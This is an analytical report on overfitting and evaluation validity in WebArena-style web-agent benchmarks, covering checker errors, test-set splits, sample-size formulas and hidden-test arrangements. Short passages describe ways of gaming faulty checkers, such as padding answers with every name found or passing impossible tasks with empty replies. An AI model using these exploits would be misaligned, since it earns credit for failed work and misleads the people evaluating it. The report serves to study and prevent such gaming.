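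Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error for the seventh model, the only test model, went from 3.90 to 4.00. Practically none of the improvement carried over. The gap was already about 1.5 points for the first method, perhaps because the seventh model was harder to predict, and it grew to 4.0 points by the end of the search. The validation and test models were the same throughout, so a difference in difficulty can hardly explain that growth. With only one test model, the result doesn't show how often such a search fails.

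A gap is evidence of overfitting if it clearly exceeds the gap of a comparable reference agent that nobody tuned on the validation tasks. The version from before the tuning is usually the best reference available. The difference between the two gaps must be larger than chance would produce, after allowing for variation between runs and for tasks that share a template or a room. Both agents need the same tasks and the same checkers, and the developer should look for differences between the validation and test sets that could affect one agent more than the other, as building size did. If there is no reference and the gap is large, users should still expect less than the validation score on tasks like those in the test, whatever the cause.

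A small gap is reassuring only for tasks like those in the test set. If the test tasks use the same sites as the validation tasks, a tip about a menu on the shopping site may raise both scores equally. The gap would stay near zero even if the agent did much worse on a different shopping site.

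## How WebArena agents do on new tasks

WebArena has no separate test set, so nobody can compute a validation-test gap for the agents on its leaderboard. The closest substitute is WebChoreArena, a 2025 benchmark with 532 new tasks on WebArena's own sites. An agent whose rules fit only the 812 public tasks should do badly there, but an agent that hasn't overfit might too, because WebChoreArena's tasks are deliberately harder.

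### A harder benchmark on the same sites

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on chores, meaning routine jobs with a clear goal that take a lot of remembering, combining or counting. In one task, the agent adds up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. In another, it reads pricing rules on one page and applies them to an order on another.

Ten of the authors wrote the tasks. They explored the sites, drafted tasks that depend on information from earlier pages, and tested them on a Claude-based agent to find its limits. They revised the drafts and turned them into 117 templates with about 4.5 tasks each. Three people per site checked every task for ambiguity and alternative solutions. The work took more than 300 hours.

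WebChoreArena has 117 tasks in the shop, 132 in the store's back office, 91 on the forum, 127 on GitLab and 65 that span several sites. It has no map tasks, partly because search on WebArena's map has been faulty since April 2025. It uses the same kinds of checker as WebArena, but its instructions specify the form of the answer more strictly.

Testing draft tasks on an agent produces a demanding benchmark, but it also lowers scores by design, especially for agents similar to the one used. People also struggled with the new tasks. Eight students attempted one task per template and completed 50.2%, compared with 78% for the students who tried WebArena. Most of their failures came from missing instructions or miscounting. The students had not been tuned on WebArena's tasks, so a 28-point drop can occur without overfitting.

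Agents usually find the right page, even when they fail the task. With GPT-4o, a general-purpose agent from the BrowserGym toolkit reached the necessary page in 81% of the shop tasks but completed only 4% of them. Because an agent can navigate WebArena's sites and still fail most of the chores, a lower score on WebChoreArena than on WebArena is weak evidence of overfitting by itself. It is more useful to check whether some agents' scores drop much more than others'.

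### SteP and Agent Workflow Memory

SteP, the agent with 14 hand-written policies, and Agent Workflow Memory, which learns routines as it works, have similar scores on the full WebArena benchmark: 33.5% and 35.5%. On WebChoreArena they are far apart. The figures come from Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *WebDART*, who compared both with their own agent, WebDART, and two others:

| Agent | WebArena | WebChoreArena with GPT-4o | WebChoreArena with GPT-5 |
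|---|---|---|---|
| SteP | 38.0% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.7% | 5.4% | 22.4% |
| BrowserGym | no figure | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| AgentOccam | 46.6% | 8.0% | 21.6% |
| WebDART | 48.1% | 15.2% | 31.2% |

All of these scores are unweighted averages across four sites, excluding map tasks and tasks that span several sites. With GPT-5, SteP completed about 14 of the 467 tasks and Agent Workflow Memory about 108. SteP completed 4 of the 91 tasks on the forum, which had been its best site on WebArena at 59.4%.

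The 19-point difference looks like the collapse that Kapoor and colleagues predicted for SteP on unfamiliar tasks, and overfitting may well explain part of it. But there are several reasons not to treat the difference as a measure of overfitting.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 added 17 points for Agent Workflow Memory, 18 for BrowserGym and 14 for AgentOccam, but only 1.3 for SteP. Something other than the model was limiting SteP's performance. Its policies may steer the model towards the wrong kind of task, or its prompts, which its developers wrote for GPT-4 Turbo, may not suit newer models. Yang and colleagues don't say how they adapted SteP to newer models or whether they checked that it still worked properly.

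They don't give a step limit either. SteP averaged about 10 actions per task on WebArena, while an early version of WebDART with GPT-4o needed 17 to 33 navigation steps on average, depending on the site. A limit that was generous for WebArena could have stopped SteP partway through many chores.

SteP's design is another possible cause, because details from the pages that one policy visited can get lost when that policy ends. That would be a serious handicap in memory tasks and a real weakness of the agent, but not one caused by tuning on WebArena. Yang and colleagues blame SteP's trouble with many nested conditions and don't mention overfitting.

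Agent Workflow Memory isn't a clean reference agent, because Yang and colleagues gave every agent in the table site tips that closely match the ones OpenAI wrote for its WebArena run. With GPT-5, it scored only 1.2 points higher than BrowserGym, so its learned routines added little. Its 22.4% mostly reflects GPT-5's performance in an ordinary scaffold with some tips.

The models also differ between the columns. SteP's WebArena figures match a run with GPT-4 Turbo, although the WebDART paper labels them GPT-4o. The GPT-4o results on WebChoreArena are closer in model strength, but SteP completed only about 9 tasks in them and Agent Workflow Memory about 24. SteP's drop from WebArena is 4 points larger than Agent Workflow Memory's, but subtracting one drop from the other, as with a reference agent, doesn't work well when both agents score so close to zero.

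The results show that SteP, as Yang and colleagues ran it, was nearly useless for chores on sites it had detailed instructions for. They don't measure how much of its 33.5% on WebArena depended on prior knowledge of the tasks. That would require running SteP with and without its 14 policies on both benchmarks, using the same model and step limit.

### ColorBrowserAgent's tips

ColorBrowserAgent's developers wrote 52 tips based on failures on WebArena. Zhou, Wang and colleagues kept the tips fixed and ran the agent on WebChoreArena with and without them, using GPT-5 and at most 30 steps. They used nothing from WebChoreArena to write the tips.

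| Tasks | Without tips | With tips | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 38.5% | 43.6% | 5.1 points |
| Forum | 27.5% | 44.0% | 16.5 points |
| Store back office | 52.2% | 58.7% | 6.5 points |
| GitLab | 33.9% | 53.5% | 19.6 points |
| Overall | 34.4% | 47.4% | 13.0 points |

The overall figures add up only if they include the 65 multi-site tasks, which the paper doesn't list separately. They imply that the agent completed about one of these tasks without tips and about 15 with them. On single-site tasks, the tips raised the success rate from 39% to 51%.

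A gain of 13 points on 532 tasks is too large to be luck. If the two versions got different results on a quarter of the tasks, the standard error would be 2.1 points, or about 3.5 with a generous allowance for tasks that share templates.

The tips helped at least as much on new tasks as on old ones, adding 13.0 points on WebChoreArena and 7.2 on WebArena-Lite. With the version without tips as the reference agent, the excess gap is 7.2 − 13.0 = −5.8 points, with a standard error of about 4. Overfitting would have made the gap positive. Since the agent had much more room to improve on WebChoreArena, it may be fairer to compare the share of failures that the tips eliminated, which is about one fifth on both benchmarks.

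This is good evidence that most of the tips contain real site knowledge. Under the guidelines, a tip was supposed to describe how the site works, such as having to choose a size before adding a product to the cart, and not how to complete one particular order. A few tips broke this rule, including the one about Nintendo game cards. That tip can hardly have helped on WebChoreArena, and the tips helped least on the shop site. But the difference between 7.2 and 13.0 points is far too imprecise to show how one or two bad tips affected a WebArena score.

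Miyai and colleagues list ColorBrowserAgent at 47.9%, but this figure most likely comes from largely the same runs as the results of Zhou, Wang and colleagues, so it probably isn't an independent confirmation. The scores for the forum and GitLab are identical. The shop scores also match if two columns in Miyai and colleagues' table were accidentally swapped. That appears to have happened, because 43.6% fits a whole number of the 117 shop tasks but not of the 132 back-office tasks.

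In the same comparison, the BrowserGym agent completed 48.3% of tasks and AgentOccam 45.1%, both with GPT-5, OpenAI's site tips and up to 50 steps. ColorBrowserAgent had beaten CUGA, the best earlier agent in its paper, by 9.5 points on WebArena, but on WebChoreArena it has no lead over a general-purpose agent with a strong model and a page of tips. The larger step limit may have helped the other agents.

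### Beyond WebArena's sites

A tip that helps with a new WebArena chore may not help on another website. ColorBrowserAgent finds its tips mainly by the page's address, but also by matching keywords and images. On a shopping site that runs different software, it would find few relevant tips or none. Zhou, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent needs more human help on a completely new kind of site and may perform unevenly until people have written enough tips for it. The agent's results without tips (65.4% on WebArena-Lite and 34.4% on WebChoreArena) are therefore a better starting point for guessing how it would do elsewhere.

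Even these results may be too optimistic, because the agent's developers chose the rest of its scaffold while working on the same sites. WebChoreArena can't test for this, since it uses those sites too.

In a small test, Miyai and colleagues gave three models 70 chores on real websites. GPT-5 completed 31.4% of them, compared with 48.3% on WebChoreArena. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 24.3%, compared with 36.8% on WebChoreArena, and GPT-4o completed 5.7%, compared with 3.4%. The models ranked in the same order on both.

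GPT-5's 17-point drop has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is probably real, but its cause is unclear. Many live sites blocked the agents, and changing content made answers hard to verify. The tasks also differed, and no untuned agent attempted both sets. The experiment gives reason to expect lower scores on live websites, but it is not evidence that familiarity with WebArena's sites had inflated the higher scores.

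### Errors in WebArena's checkers

Scores on WebArena can also be wrong because the checkers make mistakes. This matters for any claim about overfitting, since an agent can gain or lose many points without getting better or worse at using websites.

Miyai and colleagues looked for errors in the tasks that BrowserGym had failed with three different models. There were 229 such tasks among the 684 that don't involve the map. The task or its checker was at fault in about 134 of the 229, or a fifth of all 684. One of these tasks asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. An agent bought a product with a perfect rating and failed, because the reference answer is that the site can't sort by rating.

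They conclude that scores would plateau at around 80%. If so, agents that complete over 70% of tasks can gain few more points legitimately. A developer who keeps reviewing failures will increasingly find tasks where the agent did nothing wrong, and the easiest way to gain points on those is to make the agent produce whatever result the checker accepts.

Several other teams have examined the checkers, and they found errors in both directions. The most complete evidence comes from *AgentRewardBench*, in which experts reviewed the records of four agents on a sample of WebArena tasks. The published percentages correspond to 310 runs:

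| | Expert: success | Expert: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted | 64 | 17 |
| Checker rejected | 55 | 174 |

The checkers missed almost half of the successes. One agent correctly answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence but failed because the checker accepted only the park's name. The experts judged about one in five accepted runs to be failures. They could also be wrong, and when a second expert reviewed one agent's runs, the two agreed on 89% of them.

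The errors didn't affect all agents equally. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30.8% with the checkers and 55.1% with the experts, a difference of 24 points. For the agent using Llama 3.3, the difference was only 4 points. The agent using Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than the one using GPT-4o with the checkers (29.5% to 25.6%) but lower with the experts (33.3% to 42.3%). With fewer than 80 tasks per agent, neither ranking of these two is certain, but errors this uneven can create or hide a lead.

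Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 23 recorded WebArena failures and found that five were really successes. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten in the books forum, that each recommended a single book. The 95% interval for the error rate is wide, about 10% to 42%. The sample came from the runs in *AgentRewardBench*, so it isn't separate evidence about other agents.

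Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that faulty checkers overstate WebArena performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. They identify two causes. Some checkers only test whether the answer contains a certain string, so an agent can add wrong information or list every candidate and still pass. For some impossible tasks, where the reference answer is "N/A", the language model that compares the answers accepts an empty reply, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

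### The audits of WebArena Verified and WebArena-Lite

*WebArena Verified* (2025) is the most thorough repair so far. It audited all 812 tasks, corrected checkers that didn't match their tasks, and rewrote ambiguous instructions. The agent now returns its answer in a fixed format, with a status code that reports the task as done or impossible. The new checkers accept different ways of writing the same value and, for tasks that change something, examine the data behind the site.

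On the one agent tested, these changes reduced false negatives (successes that the checker rejects) by about 11%. The abstract doesn't give the change in success rate, and another agent might benefit more or less. According to the project's current documentation, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the checkers no longer use a language model or accept an answer just because it contains the right string. They can also score a recorded run without access to the live sites.

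WebArena-Lite was supposed to have fewer errors than the original because its developers had repaired 30 of its 165 tasks, but Gan and colleagues still found many successes that had been scored as failures. They ran GPT-5.5 with a memory component in four set-ups, two of which also included written guides based on procedures from earlier tasks. Reviewers then checked every failure, trusting the state of the site and screenshots over the agent's claims.

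| Set-up | Step limit | Checker | After human review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 29.70% | 35.15% | 5.45 points |
| Memory and guides | 15 | 29.70% | 36.97% | 7.27 points |
| Memory | 25 | 26.06% | 34.55% | 8.49 points |
| Memory and guides | 25 | 30.91% | 38.18% | 7.27 points |

The reviewers accepted correct answers that used a different format, included harmless extra text, or came in a different order when the task didn't specify an order. They didn't accept half-finished forms or answers without evidence from the page. Across all set-ups they recovered 47 successes, which made up between 15% and 25% of the corrected total for each set-up.

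Gan and colleagues reviewed only the runs that the checkers had marked as failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. If the checkers also passed some runs that had failed, the corrected scores are too high. The table therefore counts one kind of checker error, not the agents' true success rates.

The corrections also change the conclusion to draw from the experiment. In the checkers' original scores, the agent without guides completed six fewer tasks when the step limit was raised from 15 to 25, but after the review the drop was only one task. Most of the apparent harm came from successes that the checkers had missed.

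Some agent developers correct WebArena themselves. Andreux and colleagues changed 71 tasks with faulty labels before testing Surfer 2 and replaced the original scoring method with one they considered fairer. These changes may well have made Surfer 2's score of 69.6% more accurate, but it can't be compared with scores from the original checkers. Developers who correct a benchmark for their own agent also have a stronger incentive to look for errors that lower its score than for errors that raise it.

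### Tuning an agent to its checker

Checker errors and overfitting are separate problems, but the first makes the second easier. Suppose an agent truly completes a share s of the tasks. If the checker accepts a share a of its successes and a share b of its failures, then

score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

In the runs that experts reviewed for *AgentRewardBench*, the checkers passed 54% of the successful runs (a) and 9% of the failed ones (b). At these rates, an agent that really completes 60% of the tasks would score only 36%. If its developer taught it to phrase answers the way the checkers expect, and a rose to 90%, its score would rise 22 points to 58%, even though it completed the same tasks.

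Developers can easily do this kind of tuning without noticing, for instance by telling an agent that found the right answer to leave out the explanation next time. This makes the score more accurate, but it also gives the agent an advantage over others whose developers haven't done the same. The advantage disappears for users who don't mind an answer in a full sentence.

Raising b is worse, because the agent then gets credit for tasks it failed. Andreux and colleagues count 176 WebArena tasks that require the answer to include certain strings and only 45 that require an exact match. A prompt that tells the agent to mention every name and number it came across would help on many of the 176, but it would make the agent's answers less useful to users. For the agent that completes 60% of the tasks, raising b from 9% to 20% would add 4.4 points to its score.

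Hiding the tasks wouldn't stop agents from exploiting flaws in the checkers. If WebArena's developers wrote 400 secret tasks and scored them with the same kinds of checker, a checker that accepts only "5km" would still reject "5 km". An agent that learned to leave out the space on the public tasks would also score higher on the secret ones. The public and secret scores would be wrong in the same way, so the gap between them could be close to zero. Secrecy would only stop tricks that work on a single task, such as knowing which subforum a checker inspects.

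Hiding the tasks can even make faulty checkers harder to fix. Outsiders found most of the errors described above because they could read WebArena's tasks and reference answers and compare them with recorded runs. If the tasks were hidden, the organisers would have to find such errors themselves.

The better remedy is to fix the checkers. Dong and colleagues propose that a checker test exactly what the task states and that its developers try it on both correct and incorrect solutions. The instruction should specify any required answer format so that every agent has the same information. Fixing the checkers doesn't stop anyone from tuning on the tasks, because the tasks in WebArena Verified are as public as the originals.

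### Why scores from different papers can't isolate overfitting

Comparing a heavily tuned agent with an untuned one from another paper can give a misleading estimate of overfitting. On WebArena-Lite, GPT-5.5 scored 26% to 31% in the scaffold of Gan and colleagues, while ColorBrowserAgent scored 72.6% with GPT-5, an older model. ColorBrowserAgent had tips from WebArena, but they may not explain the whole gap of roughly 42 to 47 points, because the scaffolds may also differ in other ways.

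ColorBrowserAgent still scored 65.4% without its tips, so removing them closes only 7 points of the 42-point gap. Without either the tips or the running summary, it scored 61.7%, twice the score of the best GPT-5.5 set-up. Checker errors can't explain the rest of the gap either, since human review added at most 8.49 points to GPT-5.5's scores.

Most of the difference must come from other parts of the set-up. Gan and colleagues limited their agent to 15 or 25 actions, while ColorBrowserAgent could take 30. Their agent used a simplified text version of each page, while ColorBrowserAgent also used screenshots. In the best GPT-5.5 set-up, the most common problem was scrolling up and down without finding anything new, which caused 32 of 102 failures. Actions in an invalid format caused another nine. The papers don't contain enough information to work out how many points each difference accounts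 for.

The same agent with the same model can score very differently. On WebChoreArena's four sites, Yang and colleagues measured 21.2% for BrowserGym and 21.6% for AgentOccam, both with GPT-5. Miyai and colleagues reported corresponding averages of about 49% for both agents. One important difference is that Yang and colleagues set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning to save time and money, while Miyai and colleagues used the medium setting.

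A smaller experiment by Miyai and colleagues suggests that the reasoning setting explains much of the difference. On 102 WebChoreArena tasks, GPT-5 with low reasoning completed 17% of the calculation tasks and 6% of the tasks that require remembering a lot of information. With default reasoning, it completed 52% and 44%.

This also weakens the comparison between ColorBrowserAgent and WebDART on WebChoreArena. Zhou, Wang and colleagues consider it fair because both agents use GPT-5, but WebDART's score comes from the minimal reasoning setting, and they don't report which setting their own agent used. Much of ColorBrowserAgent's 16-point lead could therefore come from a difference in how long the model was allowed to reason. The 13-point gain from the tips doesn't have this problem as long as both versions of ColorBrowserAgent ran with the same settings.

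## What a WebArena test set would have to hold out

The tasks a WebArena test set should hold out depend on the claim its score is meant to support. Existing task templates filled in with new names would be enough to support a claim about routine jobs on WebArena's own sites, but not a claim about websites in general.

### Four levels of generality

Kapoor and colleagues state this as a principle: the more general the claim, the more the test tasks should differ from the tasks available during development. They distinguish four levels. The last column comes from their 2024 survey of 17 agent benchmarks:

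| Level | What the agent should be able to do | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| distribution-specific | one task under fixed conditions, such as grade-school maths problems | new samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| task-specific | one task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after a redesign | samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
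| domain-general | any task in one field, such as web browsing | new tasks | 1 of 8 |
| fully general | tasks in several fields, such as web browsing and robotics | new fields | 0 of 2 |

Five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set or a stated plan to create one. Another five had a held-out set of the wrong kind. For example, ALFWorld, a household benchmark, tests agents in new rooms but on the same six types of task as in training. The remaining seven had no held-out set and, by Kapoor and colleagues' count, no plan for one. That count is a little harsh, because two of the seven, MINT and τ-bench, had announced plans to add new tasks.

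WebArena was one of the seven. Kapoor and colleagues classed it as domain-general because Zhou and colleagues had criticised earlier web environments for a "lack of task diversity", which suggests that Zhou's team wanted agents to handle many different web tasks. Kapoor and colleagues say they often had to make their "best guess" about a benchmark's level, and that WebArena's aim is hard to confirm. Its emphasis on realism would also fit a task-specific benchmark. But WebArena falls short either way. A task-specific benchmark should include changes to the sites, and WebArena's sites never change. A domain-general one should include unseen tasks, for which Kapoor and colleagues suggest plane or train bookings on new websites.

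Little has changed for WebArena since the survey. Its re-checked edition, WebArena-Verified, still has 812 tasks, and researchers who need separate training and test tasks make their own splits. *EnvHarness* (2026) uses 20 tasks from each part of WebArena for training and the rest for evaluation. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) tests on 88 tasks and uses the other 724 to fill the agents' memory. Scores from splits this different aren't comparable. Researchers still use ALFWorld's official splits between seen and unseen conditions, and the official splits of Mind2Web, the one domain-general benchmark that passed the survey. A successor, *Mind2Web 2* (2025), has research tasks on live websites, and its developers have promised to update or replace tasks when the sites change.

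### Splitting by task or by template

For WebArena, "new tasks" could mean anything from a new name in an old template to a job on an unfamiliar website. One of the templates that Sodhi and colleagues list asks the agent to like a certain user's posts in a certain subreddit. SteP's "/user/" rule takes the agent straight to that user's profile, which shows all of the user's posts. An agent could also store a complete routine for this template, including how to pick out the right posts and like them. Whether these two shortcuts help on the test depends on the split:

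| Split | Stored routine for the template | The "/user/" rule |
|---|---|---|
| by task | helps | helps |
| by template | little direct use | helps with other templates that involve profiles |
| by site | little direct use | useless unless a new site runs the same forum software |
| by later version | helps if the steps are still the same | helps if profile addresses are still the same |

A split by task can put the same question in both the validation and test sets with only a user's name changed. This defeats a lookup table of memorised answers, but hardly anything else. *MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divided 581 WebArena tasks into 407 for training and 174 for testing, and 159 of the test tasks shared a template with a training task. Training raised the number of test tasks a small open model completed from 14 to 23, with the gains concentrated on the familiar templates. But only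 15 test tasks came from unfamiliar templates, and the untrained model would complete about one of them at its overall success rate, which is too few to tell whether the training carried over to new templates.

A split by template keeps all tasks from one template together, in either the training set or the test set. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) makes a similar distinction on WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks. It measures success separately on new goals for familiar tasks and on seven tasks the agent never saw in training.

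Gains can carry over to new templates. In *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents*, a model trained to rewrite web pages improved a GPT-4o agent's success rate by about 6% on both familiar and unfamiliar templates. But only 48 tasks came from unfamiliar templates, so the gain there is about three extra successes.

Even if WebArena is split by template, the "/user/" rule still helps on the held-out templates, because several forum templates involve a user's profile. Some templates also differ in little more than wording. SteP's order-search policy, for example, covers six templates, and a random split could easily put three on each side. It would be better to group templates that require the same work and keep each group on one side of the split.

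*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) splits the tasks in VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with visual tasks, by template within each website, so every site appears on both sides of the split but no template does. Because several attempts run in parallel on the same sites, the evaluation also excludes tasks that change a site, such as placing an order, leaving 201 test tasks. In the main comparison, the 95% interval for the net gain runs from 1 to 19 tasks, so even a clean split of this size gives only a rough estimate.

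### Splitting by site

If the forum is in the test set, a developer who has never worked on it has no reason to write the "/user/" rule, so the agent would have to find profiles by itself. But shortcuts that apply to the whole benchmark, such as answering "N/A" to impossible tasks, would still help.

WebArena has too few sites for this split to work well. Holding out the forum would leave 106 test tasks, and the score would depend mostly on how hard the forum is. The agent in *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) completes 70.3% of the forum tasks but 53.7% of the whole benchmark. An agent tuned on the other sites could therefore score higher on the forum than on the validation tasks and still be overfitted.

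Holding out each site in turn would reduce this problem for agents that learn automatically, since a researcher can erase their memory and start again, but human developers can't forget what they learned about the forum before they move on to GitLab.

### Later versions of the same sites

A split by version keeps the tasks and changes the websites. It tests whether an agent can cope with those changes, but not whether it can do new kinds of task.

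The test is fair only if the tasks stay the same when the site changes. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) checked this by hand for 355 tasks on GitLab, Magento (online shop software) and WordPress. Each task's goal, objects and success criteria had to match across versions, and the site still had to offer the necessary functions. Four agents learned skills on one version of each site and then worked on another version or theme. The success rate of one agent, ASI, fell from 53.7% to 41.8%. Pop-ups that blocked the page reduced it more, to 24.4%, even on the original version.

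Outdated skills probably explain only part of ASI's 12-point drop. ASI used a learned skill about 18 times per 100 tasks on the original sites and 10 times on the changed ones, so most tasks didn't involve a skill. The changed sites may simply have been harder for it.

El Hattami and colleagues separated these effects better. They moved all 180 of WebArena-Verified's GitLab tasks from GitLab 15 to versions 16 and 18. Each agent attempted them once with the memory it had built on GitLab 15 and once from scratch, learning as it went. On GitLab 18, Agent Workflow Memory completed 34.4% of the tasks with its old memory and 48.9% from scratch. Comparing the 34.4% with the 40.0% it had completed on GitLab 15 in the main experiment would understate the harm from the old memory, because GitLab 18 turned out to be easier.

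The old memory therefore left the agent 14.4 points worse off than a fresh start. Part of that difference arose because the fresh agent could learn from the new version, while El Hattami and colleagues discarded anything the agent with old memory learned there. ReasoningBank, which also stores lessons from earlier tasks, did 11.1 points worse with old memory than with a fresh start. SKILL.nb did about as well with old memory (61.7%) as without it (61.1%). It checks the state of the page before running stored code and uses written instructions instead if the check fails.

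Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, built six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, with designs from different eras of the web. They held out some goals and some versions. The untrained model serves as a reference:

| Qwen-3 4B model | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| trained on version 1 | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| trained on versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

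Training on version 1 raised success on that version by one point but lowered it on version 5 by nine. A developer who tested only on version 1 would have kept a change that made the agent much worse on version 5. Training on five versions raised success on those versions by 11 points on average and on the unseen version 6 by 7, so more than half of the gain carried over. The models were small and there were only 103 test goals, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the loss on version 5 is large.

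### Mind2Web's three test sets

Mind2Web has used several of these splits since 2023. Its tasks come from real websites, but agents work on saved pages and have to predict each next action. *Mind2Web* (2023) has 1,009 training tasks from 73 websites and three test sets:

- The cross-task set has 252 new tasks, from websites that also appear in training.
- The cross-website set has 177 tasks from new websites of familiar kinds.
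- The cross-domain set has 912 tasks from 73 websites of new kinds, covering information and services.

In Mind2Web, "domain" means a type of website. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, all of Mind2Web belongs to one domain, web browsing, so its cross-domain set holds out tasks rather than domains.

The cross-task set has the same weakness as a split of WebArena by task. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports that the set overlaps substantially with the training tasks, which could inflate scores. To fix this, *AdaptAgent* pooled the two sets, measured the similarity between every pair of tasks from the same website, and moved the tasks least like any other into a new test set. The same method could help find near-duplicate WebArena templates.

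El Hattami and colleagues ran four agents on the original test sets in 2026. The figures are shares of individual steps that the agent got right:

| Agent | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 40.3% | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 43.6% | 31.6% | 35.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 44.9% | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| SKILL.nb | 45.0% | 38.1% | 39.7% |

Every agent did worse on new websites, but that isn't necessarily because of overfitting. CodeAct doesn't store workflows or lessons from earlier tasks, yet it scored 8.6 points lower on the cross-website set than on the cross-task set. Agent Workflow Memory dropped 12.0 points, 3.4 more than CodeAct, but without error bars we can't tell whether that difference is more than chance. On the cross-domain set, Agent Workflow Memory's drop was no larger than CodeAct's. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder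 websites or tasks, which is a good reason to run a reference agent like CodeAct on any new WebArena test set.

Step scores are also a poor measure of whether an agent completes a task. No agent completed even 5% of the tasks in any of the three sets. Mind2Web is a useful precedent for choosing what to hold out, but WebArena's working sites and checkers are better for measuring task completion.

### How many tasks a test needs

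A test set also has to be large enough for a real gap to stand out from chance. Researchers commonly aim for a 5% significance level and 80% power. This means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size. If v is the success rate on the validation set and t the success rate on an equally large test set, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v(1 − v) + t(1 − t)) / (v − t)²

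The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For an agent that completes 60% of its validation tasks, the formula gives these sizes. The last column applies the design effect of 2.2 for WebArena's 3.4 tasks per template:

| Gap to detect | Independent tasks in each set | Tasks in each set if results within a template correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,200 | 9,300 |
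| 5 points | 1,500 | 3,400 |
| 10 points | 380 | 850 |
| 15 points | 170 | 370 |

Splitting WebArena in half would put 406 tasks in each set. That is enough to detect a gap of about 10 points if the tasks are independent, or about 14 points if results within a template correlate at 0.5 and the split is by template. Many plausible effects are smaller. Choosing the best of 20 equally good versions adds about 3 points to a WebArena score, and ColorBrowserAgent's tips together added 7 points on WebArena-Lite.

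A split by task would be more sensitive. Both halves would contain the same templates, so good or bad luck with a template would mostly cancel out. At the same correlation, and with every template divided evenly, this split could detect a gap of about 7 points. But overfitting to a template would raise both scores, so the split would not reveal it.

Comparing the tuned agent with a similar reference agent can reduce the number of tasks needed. Detecting an excess gap of 5 points takes about 1,600 independent tasks in each set if the two agents get different results on a quarter of the tasks, but about 630 if they differ on a tenth. This is another reason to use an earlier version of the same agent as the reference.

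### The tasks someone would have to write

A split of WebArena's 812 existing tasks would provide a clean test only for new agents whose developers kept to it from the start. For agents already tuned on all 812, the test tasks have to be new, and the existing tasks can serve as the validation set.

The size of the public set limits how small a gap a test can detect. If results within a template correlate at 0.5, the public score is so uncertain that even unlimited test tasks couldn't reliably reveal a gap smaller than about 7 points. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap would require about 400 new tasks if each had its own template, or about 880 if they came from templates of the usual size. The 400 tasks would also give a test score accurate to within about 5 points, which may matter more to a company choosing an agent than the gap does.

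Writing 400 new templates would be a large but manageable job. WebChoreArena's 117 templates took more than 300 hours, and at that rate 400 would take about 1,000. The new tasks should match the old ones in difficulty and mix of sites. Some should involve a forum user's profile in ways that no public template does, so that the test measures how far a rule like SteP's helps.

Such a test would support claims about new work on WebArena's sites, but not about other websites. It could include newer versions of the sites with few new instructions, although someone would have to check that every task and checker still worked. A claim about websites in general requires new sites, and the number of sites matters more than the number of tasks on each. If results on the same site correlate at only 0.05, 400 tasks on four new sites give about as much statistical precision as 67 independent tasks, while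 400 tasks on 40 sites give about as much as 276.

Mind2Web's cross-domain set comes close to this pattern, with about 12 tasks per website, but saved pages are much cheaper to produce than working sites with databases and checkers. Live websites don't have to be built, but they change. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. Building 40 sites by hand would be too expensive for most benchmark teams, so a test this broad probably requires generating them automatically.

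## Running a test that developers cannot see

New WebArena tasks would only be a fair test for as long as developers couldn't tune on them. Organisers have three main ways to prevent tuning. They can publish the questions and withhold the answers, run the developers' code on hidden tasks themselves, or host hidden tasks on a server that the developer's agent connects to. Each leaves something exposed:

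| Arrangement | Does the developer see the tasks? | Does the provider of a commercial model see them? |
|---|---|---|
| public questions, hidden answers | yes, before the test | yes |
| organiser runs submitted code | no, if the code can't send anything out | yes |
| organiser serves tasks to the developer's agent | yes, from the first run on | yes |

### Public questions with hidden answers

GAIA is a set of questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding a clinical trial on a government website and reading off its enrolment. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, describe 466 questions and withhold the answers to 300 of them. They count 166 public answers, though later users count 165. The hidden part works like this:

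1. The developer downloads the 300 questions and any attached files.
2. The agent answers them on the developer's own computer.
3. The developer uploads a file with one answer per question.
4. The server compares each answer with the reference, allowing only small differences in form, and posts the percentage of correct answers.

Withholding only the answers takes the organiser little effort, but anyone can work them out from the questions. People got 92% of GAIA's questions right, typically taking from 6 minutes for the simplest to 17 for the hardest. At that rate, one person could write a fairly good answer key for all 300 questions in 30 to 85 hours. A June 2026 entry on GAIA's leaderboard scored 93.36%, so that agent's answers are already a nearly complete key.

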